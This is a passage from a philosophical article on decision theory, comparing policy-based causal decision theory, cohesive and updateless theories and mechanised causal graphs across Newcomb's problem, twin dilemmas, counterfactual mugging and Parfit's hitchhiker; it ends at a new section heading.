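The expected utility of an act is then

EU(*a*) = Σ_o Cr(*o* | do(POLICY = π_D,a)) · U(*o*)

where *o* ranges over the possible outcomes, Cr gives the agent's credences and U her utilities. She performs the act with the highest value. The theory still ranks the acts in front of her, and Barnett uses this point against the complaint that an agent who thinks about policies has swapped her problem for a different one.

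The graph for Newcomb's problem has two paths from POLICY to OUTCOME, one through ACT and the other through PREDICTION and then BOX B, which stands for the contents of the opaque box. PREDICTION also depends on a node for whether the predictor is accurate. An ordinary causal agent can use the same graph, but she intervenes on ACT, which has no path to BOX B, so she takes both boxes. The PCDT agent takes one box because she intervenes on POLICY, which changes the prediction along with the act.

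One objection is that nobody chooses her own policy; she has one, and it produces her acts. Barnett replies that a policy is only a collection of pairs, each matching a problem with an act, so anyone free to choose the act in each problem is free to choose among policies. This reply seems insufficient. Freedom over each act gives the agent control of the pairs, which she already has on the accordance reading, but it doesn't follow that on Friday she controls the physical thing that the predictor examined on Wednesday. Barnett concedes that a defender of CDT could accept the reply and still say that the policy's effects are irrelevant to the decision.

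Barnett's policies are narrower than Meacham's strategies, since two policies count as the same if they prescribe the same act in the present problem. A case called Greaves' Gym shows why. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. She gets a $100 discount if she preregistered last year. She can't remember whether she did, and her credence that she did is *p*. Signing up gains her $50 if she preregistered and loses her $50 if she didn't, so its expected value is 100*p* − 50 dollars. She should sign up only if *p* is at least 0.5.

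PCDT gives the same answer, because its only policies here are "sign" and "refuse", and neither affects what she did last year. If the policies also covered preregistration, the best would be "preregister and sign", worth $50, and PCDT would recommend signing even if she was nearly certain that she had forgotten to preregister. Barnett replies that such policies don't fit the case, because if she is really unsure what she did last year, then that act was independent of the policy she now controls.

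Meacham's comprehensive strategies cover last year's decision, so they seem to lead to the less welcome answer. He admits a similar result for an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar. Cohesive decision theory tells her to go, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even though she believes she will probably drink if she goes.

The two theories also use different credences. Barnett evaluates policies with the agent's current credences, with an exception for some observations the agent makes after her policy is in place. Following the philosopher Preston Greene, Barnett argues that in the ordinary Newcomb problem the agent needs to reason from an earlier time but not from less evidence. This is correct for the dated case, because by Friday the agent has learned nothing about the boxes that she would have to ignore. The policy-variable reading recommends one-boxing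 there only because her policy already existed on Wednesday.

### Spohn's decision nodes

*Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) reaches one-boxing by a different construction. Spohn had defended two-boxing since 1976, but came to think that something was wrong with a theory of rationality whose followers complain when irrationality is rewarded. His "reflexive" graphs add a node for the decision itself to the usual graph of Newcomb's problem. By the decision he means the complex of beliefs, desires and intentions that leads to the act.

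Ellery Eells had already drawn a graph of this kind, in which an unknown factor causes both the decision and the prediction. He argued that an agent who knows her own decision situation learns nothing more about the prediction from her act, so she should take both boxes. Spohn drops the unknown factor and makes the decision the common cause of the act and the prediction. In his graph, deciding to take one box causes the predictor to expect it, so one-boxing is rational.

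Spohn removes the decision node to recover an ordinary decision graph. As Barnett explains it, Spohn then draws arrows to each of the decision's other effects from the act and from whatever caused the decision. This adds an arrow from Friday's act back to Wednesday's prediction. Spohn calls it a "shadow arrow" and denies that it represents backwards causation, since it is only what remains of their common cause, the decision, after its node is removed.

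An evidential theorist could draw such arrows wherever there is a correlation, but Spohn allows them only where the agent's own decision is the common cause. He illustrates this with two versions of a story about smoking. In one, a gene causes both the desire to smoke and lung cancer, while smoking is harmless. Someone who wants to smoke should do so, because abstaining won't remove the gene. In the other, the desire to smoke itself causes the cancer. A rational person would then not have the desire, and so would not smoke. Spohn says he remains a causal decision theorist because every arrow in the reflexive graphs is an ordinary causal arrow.

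His account requires the decision to exist by Wednesday, two days before the agent hears about the boxes. He defends this by arguing that people hold many beliefs they have never thought about, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa, and that deliberation often reveals a commitment the person already had. He admits this may be the weak part of his account. The difficulty doesn't arise in the toxin puzzle, where the agent is explicitly asked to decide before midnight.

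The reply is more convincing for Barnett's variable than for Spohn's. A general way of making decisions can exist on Wednesday even if the agent has not thought about boxes, but it is odd to say that a particular decision can. Barnett suspects that the two theories are equivalent but considers PCDT easier to use, because each value of POLICY names an act, while each value of Spohn's decision node is an entire causal model.

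### Which nodes the agent controls

Abram Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* defines updateless CDT more briefly, as the result of asking a CDT agent to choose a policy as soon as it is born. Updateless EDT is the result of asking an EDT agent to do the same. This is close to the binding reading, since choosing the policy is an event on Monday with its own effects. In the dated case, it leads to one-boxing if the choice determines what she does on Friday and the predictor can detect the choice. Monday's choice could not influence a forecast made on Sunday. Demski does not try to solve Newcomb's problem in that discussion, and describes it as a case where physical causal reasoning seems to give the wrong structure.

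One can also define updateless CDT without any choice at birth. The agent has a causal model in which some nodes are labelled "controlled". A policy specifies what she does at each of these nodes, given what she knows there, and she follows the policy with the best results.

The verdicts now depend on the labels. If she labels only Friday's act, the forecast is beyond her control and she takes both boxes. If the predictor runs a full simulation of her and she labels the simulated choice as well, her policy determines both the simulated choice and the real one, and she takes one box, even if both boxes are transparent. The arrows in the graph don't determine which labels are correct. Barnett's proposed principle is to identify POLICY with the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure.

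Even with the labels settled, she needs a way to suppose that she follows a policy. She can't set a controlled node to one value, because a policy prescribes different acts in different circumstances. Treating the policy as a list of if-then statements and conditioning on their being true would distort the result, because an ordinary "if-then" statement in logic is true whenever its "if" part is false.

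Suppose the agent who decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella has a prior probability of 0.4 for cloud and is 90% likely to carry the umbrella when it is cloudy. The statement "if it is cloudy, I leave the umbrella at home" is false only in worlds where it is cloudy and she carries it, and these have a total probability of 0.36. If she discards those worlds, the probability of cloud falls from 0.4 to 0.04/0.64, or about 0.06, so planning to leave the umbrella at home would seem to make cloud less likely.

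Everitt and colleagues consider the same danger for the evidential agent who conditions on her whole policy. They argue that she could not make rain less likely by planning to do something improbable if it rained, because she would usually have no reason to carry out the plan once it was raining, and their theory allows only plans that remain optimal at every step. A theory that ranks policies from the prior and never re-ranks them lacks this safeguard, so it needs a supposition that changes how the agent responds to clouds without changing how likely clouds are.

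### Decisions, decision rules and observations

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) provides a supposition of this kind. In a mechanised causal graph, each ordinary variable has another variable, called its mechanism, that sets its probabilities given its direct causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. Setting the rule to "leave the umbrella at home when it is cloudy" changes what she does when it is cloudy but leaves the probability of cloud at 0.4.

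In Newcomb's problem, the decision rule influences the mechanism behind the prediction, because the predictor's forecast depends on how she decides. Let D be the decision, R the rule, U the utility and *obs* what she has observed. The two causal theories then calculate different quantities:

CDT: E[U | do(D = *d*), *obs*]

Updateless CDT: E[U | do(R = *r*)]

Intervening on D doesn't change the forecast, but intervening on R changes both the decision and the forecast. R therefore plays the same role as Barnett's POLICY, except that R's values are complete functions from observations to acts.

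The formulas differ in two respects that can be varied separately. Updateless CDT intervenes on the rule, and it leaves out *obs*. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the predictor puts in the million if and only if it forecasts that the agent will take only one box on seeing the money there. The table shows what each combination recommends in the original problem, and in the transparent one when the agent can see the million.

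| She intervenes on | She conditions on what she sees | Original problem | Transparent problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision | Yes | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| The decision | No | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| The decision rule | Yes | One box | Both boxes |
| The decision rule | No | One box | One box |

In the transparent problem, before she looks, the rule "one box if I see the million, both if I don't" is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, and always taking both is worth $11,000. If she conditions on seeing the million, she compares $1,000,000 for one box with $1,001,000 for both, so choosing a rule no longer leads her to take one box. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent who wants to act as she would have precommitted to must both choose a rule and stop conditioning on her observations.

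They also remark that it is hard to find a reasonable problem in which an agent who conditions on her observations would choose differently by selecting a rule instead of a decision. For causal theories, the original Newcomb problem seems to be one. The agent takes both boxes if she intervenes on her decision and one box if she intervenes on her rule, even though she has no relevant observations to ignore. So the time from which her rule counts as a cause can affect her choice even when it makes no difference which evidence she leaves out.

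Evaluating decision rules also removes a circularity. Suppose the predictor fills the second transparent box if and only if it forecasts one-boxing, and the agent takes one box if and only if she sees that the second box is empty. Every forecast is then false. In a causal graph, the decision and the prediction would affect each other. If the prediction instead depends on her rule, and concerns what she would do if she saw that the second box was full, there is no loop and every rule allows an accurate forecast.

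MacDermott and colleagues describe how an experimenter could in principle measure the quantities each theory needs. For CDT, the experimenter finds similar agents and randomly assigns them acts in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. For updateless CDT, the experimenter assigns them decision rules instead. In the dated case, these rules could affect the forecast if assigned on Tuesday but not if assigned on Thursday.

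When two agents share source code, the graphs don't settle what intervening on one agent's rule changes. Suppose each agent must cooperate or defect, with the same incentives as the two strangers who could be honest or cheat. If the intervention changes only that agent's physical program, the other agent's choice stays the same and updateless CDT recommends defecting. If it changes how the shared code turns into behaviour wherever it runs, both choices change together and cooperation is better. MacDermott and colleagues call the second kind of dependence logical causation and use it to define FDT.

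## Predictions and copies made before or after the policy exists

On the binding and policy-variable readings, the agent's policy can influence a forecast only if the policy exists before the predictor makes the forecast. In the dated case, the agent came into existence on Monday and the predictor examined her on Wednesday. If the predictor had instead made an equally accurate forecast on Sunday, before she existed, by studying whoever designed her, both readings would imply that she should take both boxes. The policy's starting time, the earliest moment from which a theory treats the policy as having effects, can therefore determine the verdict in Newcomb's problem.

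### The date of the forecast

The values below are for a predictor who is right 99% of the time. As before, *p* is her credence that the opaque box is full.

| The predictor makes the forecast | Policy of taking one box | Policy of taking both | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the policy starts | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box, by $979,000 |
| Before the policy starts | *p* × $1,000,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | Both boxes, by $1,000 |

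Sunday's forecast and her policy may still match, because both depend on the designer. But an intervention on the policy cuts the arrow from the designer to the policy and leaves the forecast unchanged. A policy theorist therefore holds Sunday's forecast fixed, as an ordinary causal theorist does with every forecast.

The agent may not know the date. Let *q* be her credence that the predictor made the forecast after her policy started. Her policy doesn't affect the date, so *q* is the same whichever policy she considers, and one-boxing is better if

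*q* × $979,000 > (1 − *q*) × $1,000

This holds whenever *q* is greater than 1/980, or about 0.1%. An agent who is 99% sure that the forecast came first should still take one box, for an expected gain of 0.01 × $979,000 − 0.99 × $1,000 = $8,800.

The threshold is low mainly because the prizes are so unequal. Lowering the predictor's accuracy from 99% to 60% raises the threshold only to 1/200, whereas cutting the large prize to $10,000 with accuracy still at 99% raises it to about 1/10.

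### A forecast from before the agent's birth

Meacham describes a case in which the forecast is made before the agent is born. She can bind herself to any choice, but nothing she does can influence the forecast. She takes both boxes and gets only $1,000, which Meacham counts against CDT.

Meacham also claims that his cohesive rules avoid the "why ain'cha rich?" objection. The evidential version does avoid it here, because the opaque box is 99% likely to be full given that the agent follows a strategy of taking one box, no matter when the predictor filled it. The causal version doesn't avoid it on any of the three readings, because the agent's acts can't change the prediction, she could not have bound herself before she was born, and she had no policy yet for the predictor to examine. She takes both boxes and usually finds the opaque one empty, like the self-binding causal agent in Meacham's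 example.

An ur-prior does not help, because it comes before the agent's evidence only in the sense that it leaves the evidence out. An agent who reasons from one can be ignorant of everything that happened before her birth and still be unable to cause any of it.

In a footnote, Meacham attributes the objection's force to the fact that ideal followers of a theory can expect ahead of time that they will generally end up richer by choosing one act, yet choose another when the time comes. If "expect" means that they would take one-boxing as a sign of wealth, this describes the causal cohesive agent, who knows that people who take one box are mostly rich. If it means that they expect one-boxing to *make* them richer, it doesn't describe her, because at no point in her life would one-boxing have done so. But that reading also excludes the self-binding causal agent, and Meacham counts the case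 against that agent. So by his own standard, his conclusion should cover only the evidential version.

Sjölander (2026) makes the other standard more precise in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. Sjölander complains that writers often claim that one decision theory outperforms another without defining performance, and proposes measuring how a population would fare if an outside intervention, such as education, made everyone in it follow the theory. Suppose that schools teach everyone to take one box, and that the predictor filled each pupil's box before the pupil was born. The lessons can't change what is in the boxes, so every pupil ends up $1,000 poorer than if the schools had taught two-boxing. Among untaught people, the one-boxers are still much richer on average. Anyone who judges theories by this second comparison will find the causal cohesive theory no better than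 CDT here.

### Where Barnett puts the start

The arithmetic above assumes a starting time, which a theory needs some way to find. Barnett's rule is to start from the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For an AI system, this is the original source code, whether the programmer saved it in a file or wrote it on a napkin, as long as a causal chain connects it to the machine that runs it. For a human being, it is some collection of neurons.

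On this rule, a forecast can be made before an agent exists but after her policy does. Suppose a programmer writes an agent's complete code on a napkin, a predictor reads it and fills the boxes, and an engineer later builds the machine. PCDT recommends taking one box, because the code on the napkin influenced the forecast. A human agent's genes affect how she will come to make decisions, but presumably they don't implement a decision procedure, so PCDT recommends taking both boxes in Meacham's case.

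Other physical starting points would give other answers. *Decision theory*, an online post about Pearl's causal graphs, describes agents that model their own "innards", the circuitry between their inputs and outputs. If the innards are those of the finished machine, they didn't exist in March, and an agent that considers only the effects of changing them will take both boxes.

Barnett applies the rule to a blackmail case from Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A researcher has copied an AI agent's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 each unless she pays him $100 to stop it, and he will release it only if he is confident that she will pay. After he makes the copy but before he decides, she can alter herself so that she would never pay. Soares and Fallenstein argue that even a causal agent who chooses policies would decline. The researcher already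 has his copy, so altering herself wouldn't deter him, and if he did release the virus, she would lose $150 instead of $100.

Barnett replies that the policy is the original code, from which the researcher made his copy. A policy of refusing to pay therefore causes him to hold the virus back, and it also has her accept the alteration. Barnett thinks the whole disagreement is about when the policy starts. It can deter the researcher if it starts with the original code, but not if it starts after he has made the copy.

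The rule has to limit how far back a policy can begin, and Hilary Greaves pointed out to Barnett that determinism makes this difficult. In a deterministic universe, someone who knew the first state of the universe could work out the agent's policy. If the policy began at that first state, it would exist before any predictor, and the agent would take one box no matter how early the prediction was made.

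Barnett answers that the first state of the universe determines the policy but neither implements it nor represents a later system that does. This answer relies on accounts of computation, such as David Chalmers's, on which a physical system runs a given program only if it has a suitable causal structure. Barnett also argues that we might grant that an agent controls the code she is running without granting that she controls the researcher who wrote it.

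This answers the objection as Greaves put it, because fixing what a program will be is different from running it. But it doesn't explain why the agent's control should begin with the implementation. If physics is deterministic, the early universe settled the contents of her code just as it settled what the researcher would do. An ordinary causal theorist could grant everything Barnett says about implementation and still hold that the agent's control begins with the act.

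Another difficulty is deciding what counts as part of the policy. In a footnote, Barnett discusses a smoking case like Spohn's, with a brain lesion in place of the gene. Barnett thinks the agent should smoke if she enjoys it, because her policy has no effect on the lesion. But if her policy is a collection of neurons, and the lesion helps determine how they work, the lesion could count as part of the policy. She would then seem to control whether she has it, and PCDT would imply that she shouldn't smoke. Barnett thinks it more natural to treat the lesion as an influence on the policy, but admits that where to draw the line in general "appears worryingly arbitrary".

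The same worry applies to dates. A person's way of making decisions develops over many years, and nothing obvious marks the day her neurons first implement it. She could treat the starting date as uncertain and use the calculation with *q*. Because the threshold is so low, she would then take one box in most cases where the forecast was made after her early childhood. But it makes sense to be unsure of the date only if there is a correct one, and Barnett's rule may not supply one for human beings.

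One could instead choose the starting time by asking what a theory of rational choice is for. *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* repairs an earlier theory of Gauthier's and argues that intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer either the repaired theory or CDT. It compares the two by how well they serve the purposes for which people ordinarily use the notion of rationality. If one of those purposes is teaching people how to decide, there would be some reason to start the policy when teaching can first affect it. The policy could not then affect Meacham's forecast, though its exact starting date would still be unsettled.

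### What the predictor looks at

A forecast can be made long after the policy starts and still not depend on it. Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that a predictor using present technology could sort people into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and forecast that each person will do what most people in that category have done before. Such a predictor would be far from perfect, but it could be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to disagree. Neal thinks it is rational to take both boxes when the predictor works this way.

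A policy theorist should often agree with him. The agent may have had her policy for twenty years when the predictor puts her in a category. But if the policy didn't help send her to college or raise her blood pressure, she would be in the same category, with the same forecast, if she had a different policy. Taking both boxes is then better by $1,000, just as it would be if the forecast had been made before the policy existed. One-boxing has its $979,000 advantage only if the forecast depends on the policy or on something the policy causes.

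It can be hard to tell whether a category meets this condition. If the agent studied philosophy because of how she reasons, and the predictor expects philosophers to take both boxes, then her general way of reasoning influenced the forecast. But Barnett's POLICY variable covers only what she does in the present problem, and it isn't clear that an agent who differed only in taking one box would have studied something else.

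Neal also doubts that a choice can exist before the agent has thought about the problem. He says a proper Newcomb problem must give her ample time to think *after* the predictor has filled the boxes, because earlier thinking might influence the forecast. He objects to Spohn's view that deliberation only reveals a decision she had already made, since people can reconsider and reach a quite different conclusion. This objection is good against Spohn but weaker against Barnett, because a decision procedure can include ways of reconsidering. An agent who changes her mind on Friday may be running the same procedure that the predictor examined on Wednesday. Barnett would have a problem only if Friday's thinking replaced that procedure with a new one.

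Neal argues that a predictor could be almost perfect only by simulating the agent's thoughts, which is beyond present technology. According to functionalism about consciousness, whether something has experiences depends on how it works, not on what it is made of. On this view, an accurate simulation of the agent would be conscious, and the agent could not tell whether she was the real participant or the simulated one. Neal concludes that in this case CDT itself recommends taking one box.

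Suppose the simulation is perfect and she wants the real participant to be rich, whichever of the two she is. Let *c* be her credence that she is the simulation. Taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million if she is the simulation, and costs her $1,000 if she is the real participant. One-boxing is therefore better if *c* × $1,000,000 is more than (1 − *c*) × $1,000, that is, if *c* exceeds 1/1,001.

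This calculation ranks acts, not policies, so it needs no starting time. It would give a causal agent a reason to take one box even if the predictor ran its simulation before she was born, as long as she couldn't rule out being the simulation. She has no such reason if the predictor relied on anything less than a conscious copy of her, or if she cares only about money she will spend herself.

### Twins and their common source

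The same questions arise when the agent faces a copy of herself instead of a predictor. In Barnett's version of the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent and her psychological twin reason the same way, and each must cooperate or defect. The twin is in another room and has already chosen.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
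| Agent defects | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

For the agent, these payoffs match those of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of the full box. Barnett follows David Lewis in treating the two problems as equivalent. A predictor could forecast what the agent will do by building a replica of the agent and observing what the replica does, and a twin is such a replica.

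Barnett thinks the problem is incomplete until we know how the twins came to be alike, and gives two possible histories. In one, a professor writes a precise decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two students each build a machine that runs it. In the other, the professor writes only that each student should design an agent that uses their favourite decision theory. The students don't communicate but happen to write the same algorithm.

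When the students copy the algorithm from the whiteboard, the writing on the whiteboard is the earliest thing that implements it, so that writing is the policy of both machines. If the students make no mistakes, a policy of cooperating causes both machines to cooperate and is worth $1,000,000 to the agent, while a policy of defecting is worth $1,000. PCDT therefore recommends cooperating.

When the students design their agents independently, the professor's instruction doesn't implement any algorithm. The agent's policy begins with her own student's design, which has no effect on the other machine. If her credence that her twin cooperates is *s*, cooperating is worth *s* × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000 more, so PCDT recommends defecting. An agent who doesn't know which history is hers should cooperate if her credence that the algorithm came from the whiteboard is above 1/1,000.

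Suppose the students had the same teacher for years, so they were almost certain to write the same algorithm. PCDT would still recommend defecting, since the teacher influenced both designs without implementing either. If one student had secretly copied the other's finished design, PCDT would recommend cooperating. The two machines run the same code in both cases, and they could be equally certain to act alike.

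This fits badly with Barnett's original reason for one-boxing, which is that a rational agent knows the prediction will reliably track her choice and so should not hold the prediction fixed. The independently designed twin tracks her choice just as reliably, and a predictor who made its forecast before she was born may do so too. Barnett can reply that reliable tracking is not enough without a causal route from the policy, because EDT goes wrong by relying on mere correlations. But then the reason for one-boxing has to be the causal route, and someone who was persuaded by the tracking will want to cooperate in both histories.

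Neal recommends defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma under its usual assumptions, which he notes leave out most people's actual motives. He compares the dilemma to an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, a simpler case he introduces to make causal intuitions easier to apply. His conclusion matches Barnett's for the independent designers, but it doesn't settle what to do when both machines have copied one algorithm.

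Meacham's global rule, which has each agent rank strategies for everyone at once, doesn't help the independently designed twins if each twin cares only about her own money. Like the two strangers who could cheat each other, each twin ranks highest a global strategy in which she defects and the other cooperates, so both defect and get $1,000. They would cooperate if the rule limited them to global strategies that gave both the same act, but it allows strategies that give each agent a different act.

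Now suppose that both twins value the total amount of money that they receive.

| Acts | Total |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $2,000,000 |
| One cooperates, one defects | $1,001,000 |
| Both defect | $2,000 |

Both twins rank mutual cooperation highest, so the global rule has them cooperate. CDT now has them cooperate too, because cooperating raises the total from $1,001,000 to $2,000,000 if the other twin cooperates and from $2,000 to $1,001,000 if the other twin defects. The twins cooperate because their values have changed, and the global rule makes no difference in either version.

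It can make a difference when agents with shared values need to coordinate. Suppose the twins each gain 10 units if both press the left button, 1 unit if both press the right button, and nothing if they press different ones. A causal agent who is 95% sure that her twin will press the right button expects 0.95 from pressing right and 0.5 from pressing left, so she presses right, even though the best global strategy is for both to press left.

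The global rule also does not restore one-boxing when the predictor makes its forecast before the agent is born. If the predictor counts as an agent, a global strategy covers its acts as well as hers, and the strategy she ranks highest has the predictor fill the box and has her take both boxes. She therefore takes both, and if the predictor foresaw this, she gets $1,000.

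## Choosing without conditioning on what one has seen

A policy's start date determines which events it can influence, but not which facts the agent may use to rank her policies. She could treat her policy as a cause from Monday onward and still use everything she has learned by Friday. Or she could set aside everything she has learned and still treat her influence as beginning with Friday's act. A causal theory of policies therefore needs both a causal starting point, from which the policy has effects, and an evidential starting point, the evidence on which its probabilities are based.

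### An earlier time or less evidence

In the ordinary Newcomb problem, only the causal starting point matters, since the agent has seen nothing she would have to ignore. Barnett takes this point from *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018), where it is the basis for an objection to ranking strategies by an ur-prior.

Greene imagines that the predictor makes its forecast at noon on July 1, 2017. A causal agent who could bind herself would commit to one box before noon and to both boxes after noon. But an agent who reasons from an ur-prior has no evidence about the date, so she has to consider the probability *q* that the predictor has not yet made its forecast. If the predictor is perfect, committing to one box is better when *q* × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, or when *q* is above 0.001.

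Suppose the ur-prior spreads its probability evenly over 10,000 possible days. The agent should take one box if the predictor acts on the 5,000th day, but both boxes if it acts on the fifth. If the small prize were $500,000, she should take both boxes whenever the predictor acts in the first half of the period. Greene thinks these probabilities may be impossible to specify, and objects to basing the choice on them even if they can be, because following a theory that recommends one-boxing still has the best effects in all these cases.

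The objection is strongest on the binding reading, where a strategy has effects only from the moment the agent commits to it, so she needs to know when that moment is. It is weaker on the policy-variable reading. Meacham's strategies give instructions for decision problems, and a decision problem includes the agent's current credences. The instruction for Friday's problem therefore matters only in worlds where she faces that problem with her Friday credences. If she then believes, correctly, that the predictor examined her on Wednesday, her policy existed before the forecast in all of those worlds, so she can rank strategies by an ur-prior without guessing today's date.

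### A coin that landed tails

The evidential starting point matters when the agent learns something relevant before she chooses. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced. In Barnett's version, a wealthy psychologist tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he gives the agent $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid him $5 had it landed tails. The coin lands tails, and he explains all this and asks her for the $5.

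According to both CDT and EDT, she should keep her money. She knows that the coin landed tails, so paying would cost her $5 and gain her nothing.

The advice of PCDT, Barnett's policy-based theory, depends on how the agent treats the coin. Her policy existed before the toss, and it influences what the psychologist predicts. If she conditions on tails, the prediction no longer matters and refusing is better by $5. If she treats the coin as still undecided, the two policies have these values:

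Pay on tails: ½ × (−$5) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,997.50

Refuse on tails: ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0

Both calculations count the effects of her policy from the same date. Paying comes out ahead in one of them because it leaves out the result of the toss.

Barnett admits that this puts PCDT at a disadvantage, since CDT and EDT need no extra principle to decide the case. To settle it, Barnett proposes that the agent should not condition on the outcome of anything that happens after her policy starts and before she acts. She should treat each such outcome as a random draw from its probability distribution, even if she knows how it turned out, and so she pays the $5.

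One worry is that a swindler could exploit her by tossing the coin until it lands tails and then asking for $5, with no intention of ever giving anyone a million. Barnett replies that this is a different decision problem, in which PCDT would advise her to refuse. That is correct if she knows about the trick, but Barnett describes the victim as unwitting. Let *h* be her credence that the psychologist is honest, leaving aside how the coin landed. Paying is then better if

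*h* × $499,997.50 > (1 − *h*) × $5

This holds whenever *h* is above about 1/100,000, so she should pay even a man who is almost certainly a swindler. If her credence is accurate, this is a good bet judged by the prior. But swindlers who know how she reasons have a motive to approach her, and the more of them there are, the lower *h* should be.

### How much evidence to leave out

In Barnett's rule, the date when a policy starts determines both what the policy can influence and which facts the agent ignores. In Meacham's theory, if the initial credences are an ur-prior, the agent ignores all her evidence, however old, but the ur-prior doesn't determine when her strategy begins to have effects.

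The two approaches agree about the psychologist's coin, because he tosses it after the agent's policy starts. They disagree if he tosses it earlier. Suppose he tosses it on Sunday, the day before the agent comes into existence. On Wednesday he examines her and predicts whether she would pay. On Friday he tells her that the coin landed tails and asks for $5.

Barnett's agent conditions on Sunday's toss because it doesn't fall between her policy and her act, so she keeps her $5. An ur-prior includes no evidence about the toss, so it gives heads and tails equal probability. On the binding and policy-variable readings, her policy still influences Wednesday's prediction, so the causal version of Meacham's theory assigns paying a value of $499,997.50. The table compares the two approaches as the dates change.

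| Coin toss | Prediction | Barnett's rule | Causal ranking from an ur-prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the policy starts | After the policy starts | Pay: better by $499,997.50 | Pay: better by $499,997.50 |
| Before the policy starts | After the policy starts | Refuse: better by $5 | Pay: better by $499,997.50 |
| After the policy starts | Before the policy starts | Refuse: better by $2.50 | Refuse: better by $2.50 |
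| Before the policy starts | Before the policy starts | Refuse: better by $5 | Refuse: better by $2.50 |

If the prediction comes before the agent chooses her policy, ignoring how the coin landed isn't enough to make paying worthwhile. Her policy then can't influence whether she would receive the million, and a policy of paying just adds an even chance of losing $5.

The table follows Barnett's formal definition, which depends on when an event happens. Barnett elsewhere describes PCDT more loosely as not conditioning on observations the agent makes in her lifetime. The agent learns about Sunday's toss on Friday, so under that wording she would ignore it and pay.

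Awkwardly, Barnett's rule makes paying a mistake if the psychologist tosses the coin late on Sunday but worth almost half a million dollars if he tosses it early on Monday, even though the agent's policy has no influence on the coin in either case. A human agent's policy has no clear starting date, so it may also be unclear whether a toss comes before or after the policy starts.

An ur-prior avoids this arbitrary line but creates another difficulty. Suppose there might have been a second psychologist, who gives $1,000,000 to anyone he predicts would refuse the first psychologist's request. Barnett's rule lets the agent use the good evidence she had, before her policy started, that no such person exists. An ur-prior leaves this evidence out, so she has to weigh the worlds where the first psychologist rewards willingness to pay against the worlds where the second rewards willingness to refuse.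 If the ur-prior makes these rewards equally likely, they cancel out, and refusing is better because it saves her $5. The figure of $499,997.50 therefore assumes that the ur-prior gives little weight to people who would reward the opposite policy.

### A promise in the desert

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, the agent who pays benefits from her willingness to pay, unlike the agent who pays in counterfactual mugging. Her car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and the only other driver nearby is a stranger. She offers him a large reward to drive her home, but she can pay only once they arrive. She cannot lie convincingly, so he can tell whether she will pay.

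Suppose the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to her and the reward is $1,000. If her policy is to pay, the stranger rescues her and she ends up with $999,000. If her policy is to refuse, he leaves her in the desert and she gets nothing. But once she is home, paying only costs her $1,000. Barnett points out that a causal or evidential agent would refuse at that point, so the stranger would leave her behind. The PCDT agent doesn't condition on having arrived home, because her arrival comes after her policy starts. She pays, so the stranger rescues her.

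The causal starting point is fairly clear here, since the stranger judges her by looking at her and listening to her. Even so, on the accordance reading, the causal version of Meacham's theory implies that she should refuse to pay. Her payment at home doesn't cause the rescue, so supposing that she pays makes no difference to what the stranger decides. Meacham therefore has a strong reason to prefer one of the other readings, because his rule should prescribe what the agent would have bound herself to do, and in the desert she would certainly have bound herself to pay.

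### Two transparent boxes

Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes has nearly the same structure. Seeing the million corresponds to arriving home, and leaving the $1,000 behind corresponds to paying the reward. But the agent may first hear of the boxes when she is already looking at them, so she may have had no chance to promise anything. As Greene points out, McClennen's resolute choice then recommends taking both boxes, because it relies on resolutions that the agent has actually made.

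The evidential versions of Meacham's rules recommend one-boxing here no matter when the predictor made its forecast, provided the initial credences leave out what is in the boxes. The causal version agrees under three conditions:

- Following a strategy has to mean more than performing the acts it prescribes, as it does on the binding and policy-variable readings.
- The commitment or policy has to exist before the predictor makes its forecast.
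- The initial credences have to leave out what the agent sees in the boxes.

If all three hold, a strategy of taking one box on seeing the million is better than always taking both by about $979,000. If either of the first two fails, the strategy doesn't influence the forecast, and taking both boxes on seeing the million is worth *p* × $1,000 more than taking one, where *p* is the initial probability that the million is there. If only the third fails, she starts out certain that the million is there, and taking both boxes is better by $1,000.

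Barnett also recommends one-boxing here, because the forecast comes after the policy starts, so the agent ignores its result. FDT recommends the same, and MacDermott and colleagues attribute this to FDT not conditioning on observations.

Greene mentions a principle from Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve that counts against taking one box when the contents are hidden but both when they are visible. If an agent can tell that one option would seem best to her whatever she learned, the principle requires her to choose that option now. So an agent who would take both boxes whether she saw the million or an empty box should also take both when she can't see inside. Greene notes that the principle only requires the same choice in both versions of the problem, so a theorist can satisfy it by always taking one box or always taking both.

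In these calculations, the predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing the million. In Meacham's harsher version, the predictor leaves the box empty if she would take one box on seeing the million but both on seeing an empty box. She therefore has a good chance at the million only if she would take one box whatever she sees. With a 99% accurate predictor, this policy has an expected value of $990,000, but one time in a hundred she finds the box empty and must take it anyway, leaving the visible $1,000 behind. This outcome helps to explain why Frank Arntzenius, as Greene reports, calls people who favour one-boxing with transparent boxes "insane".

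### A bomb in the left-hand box

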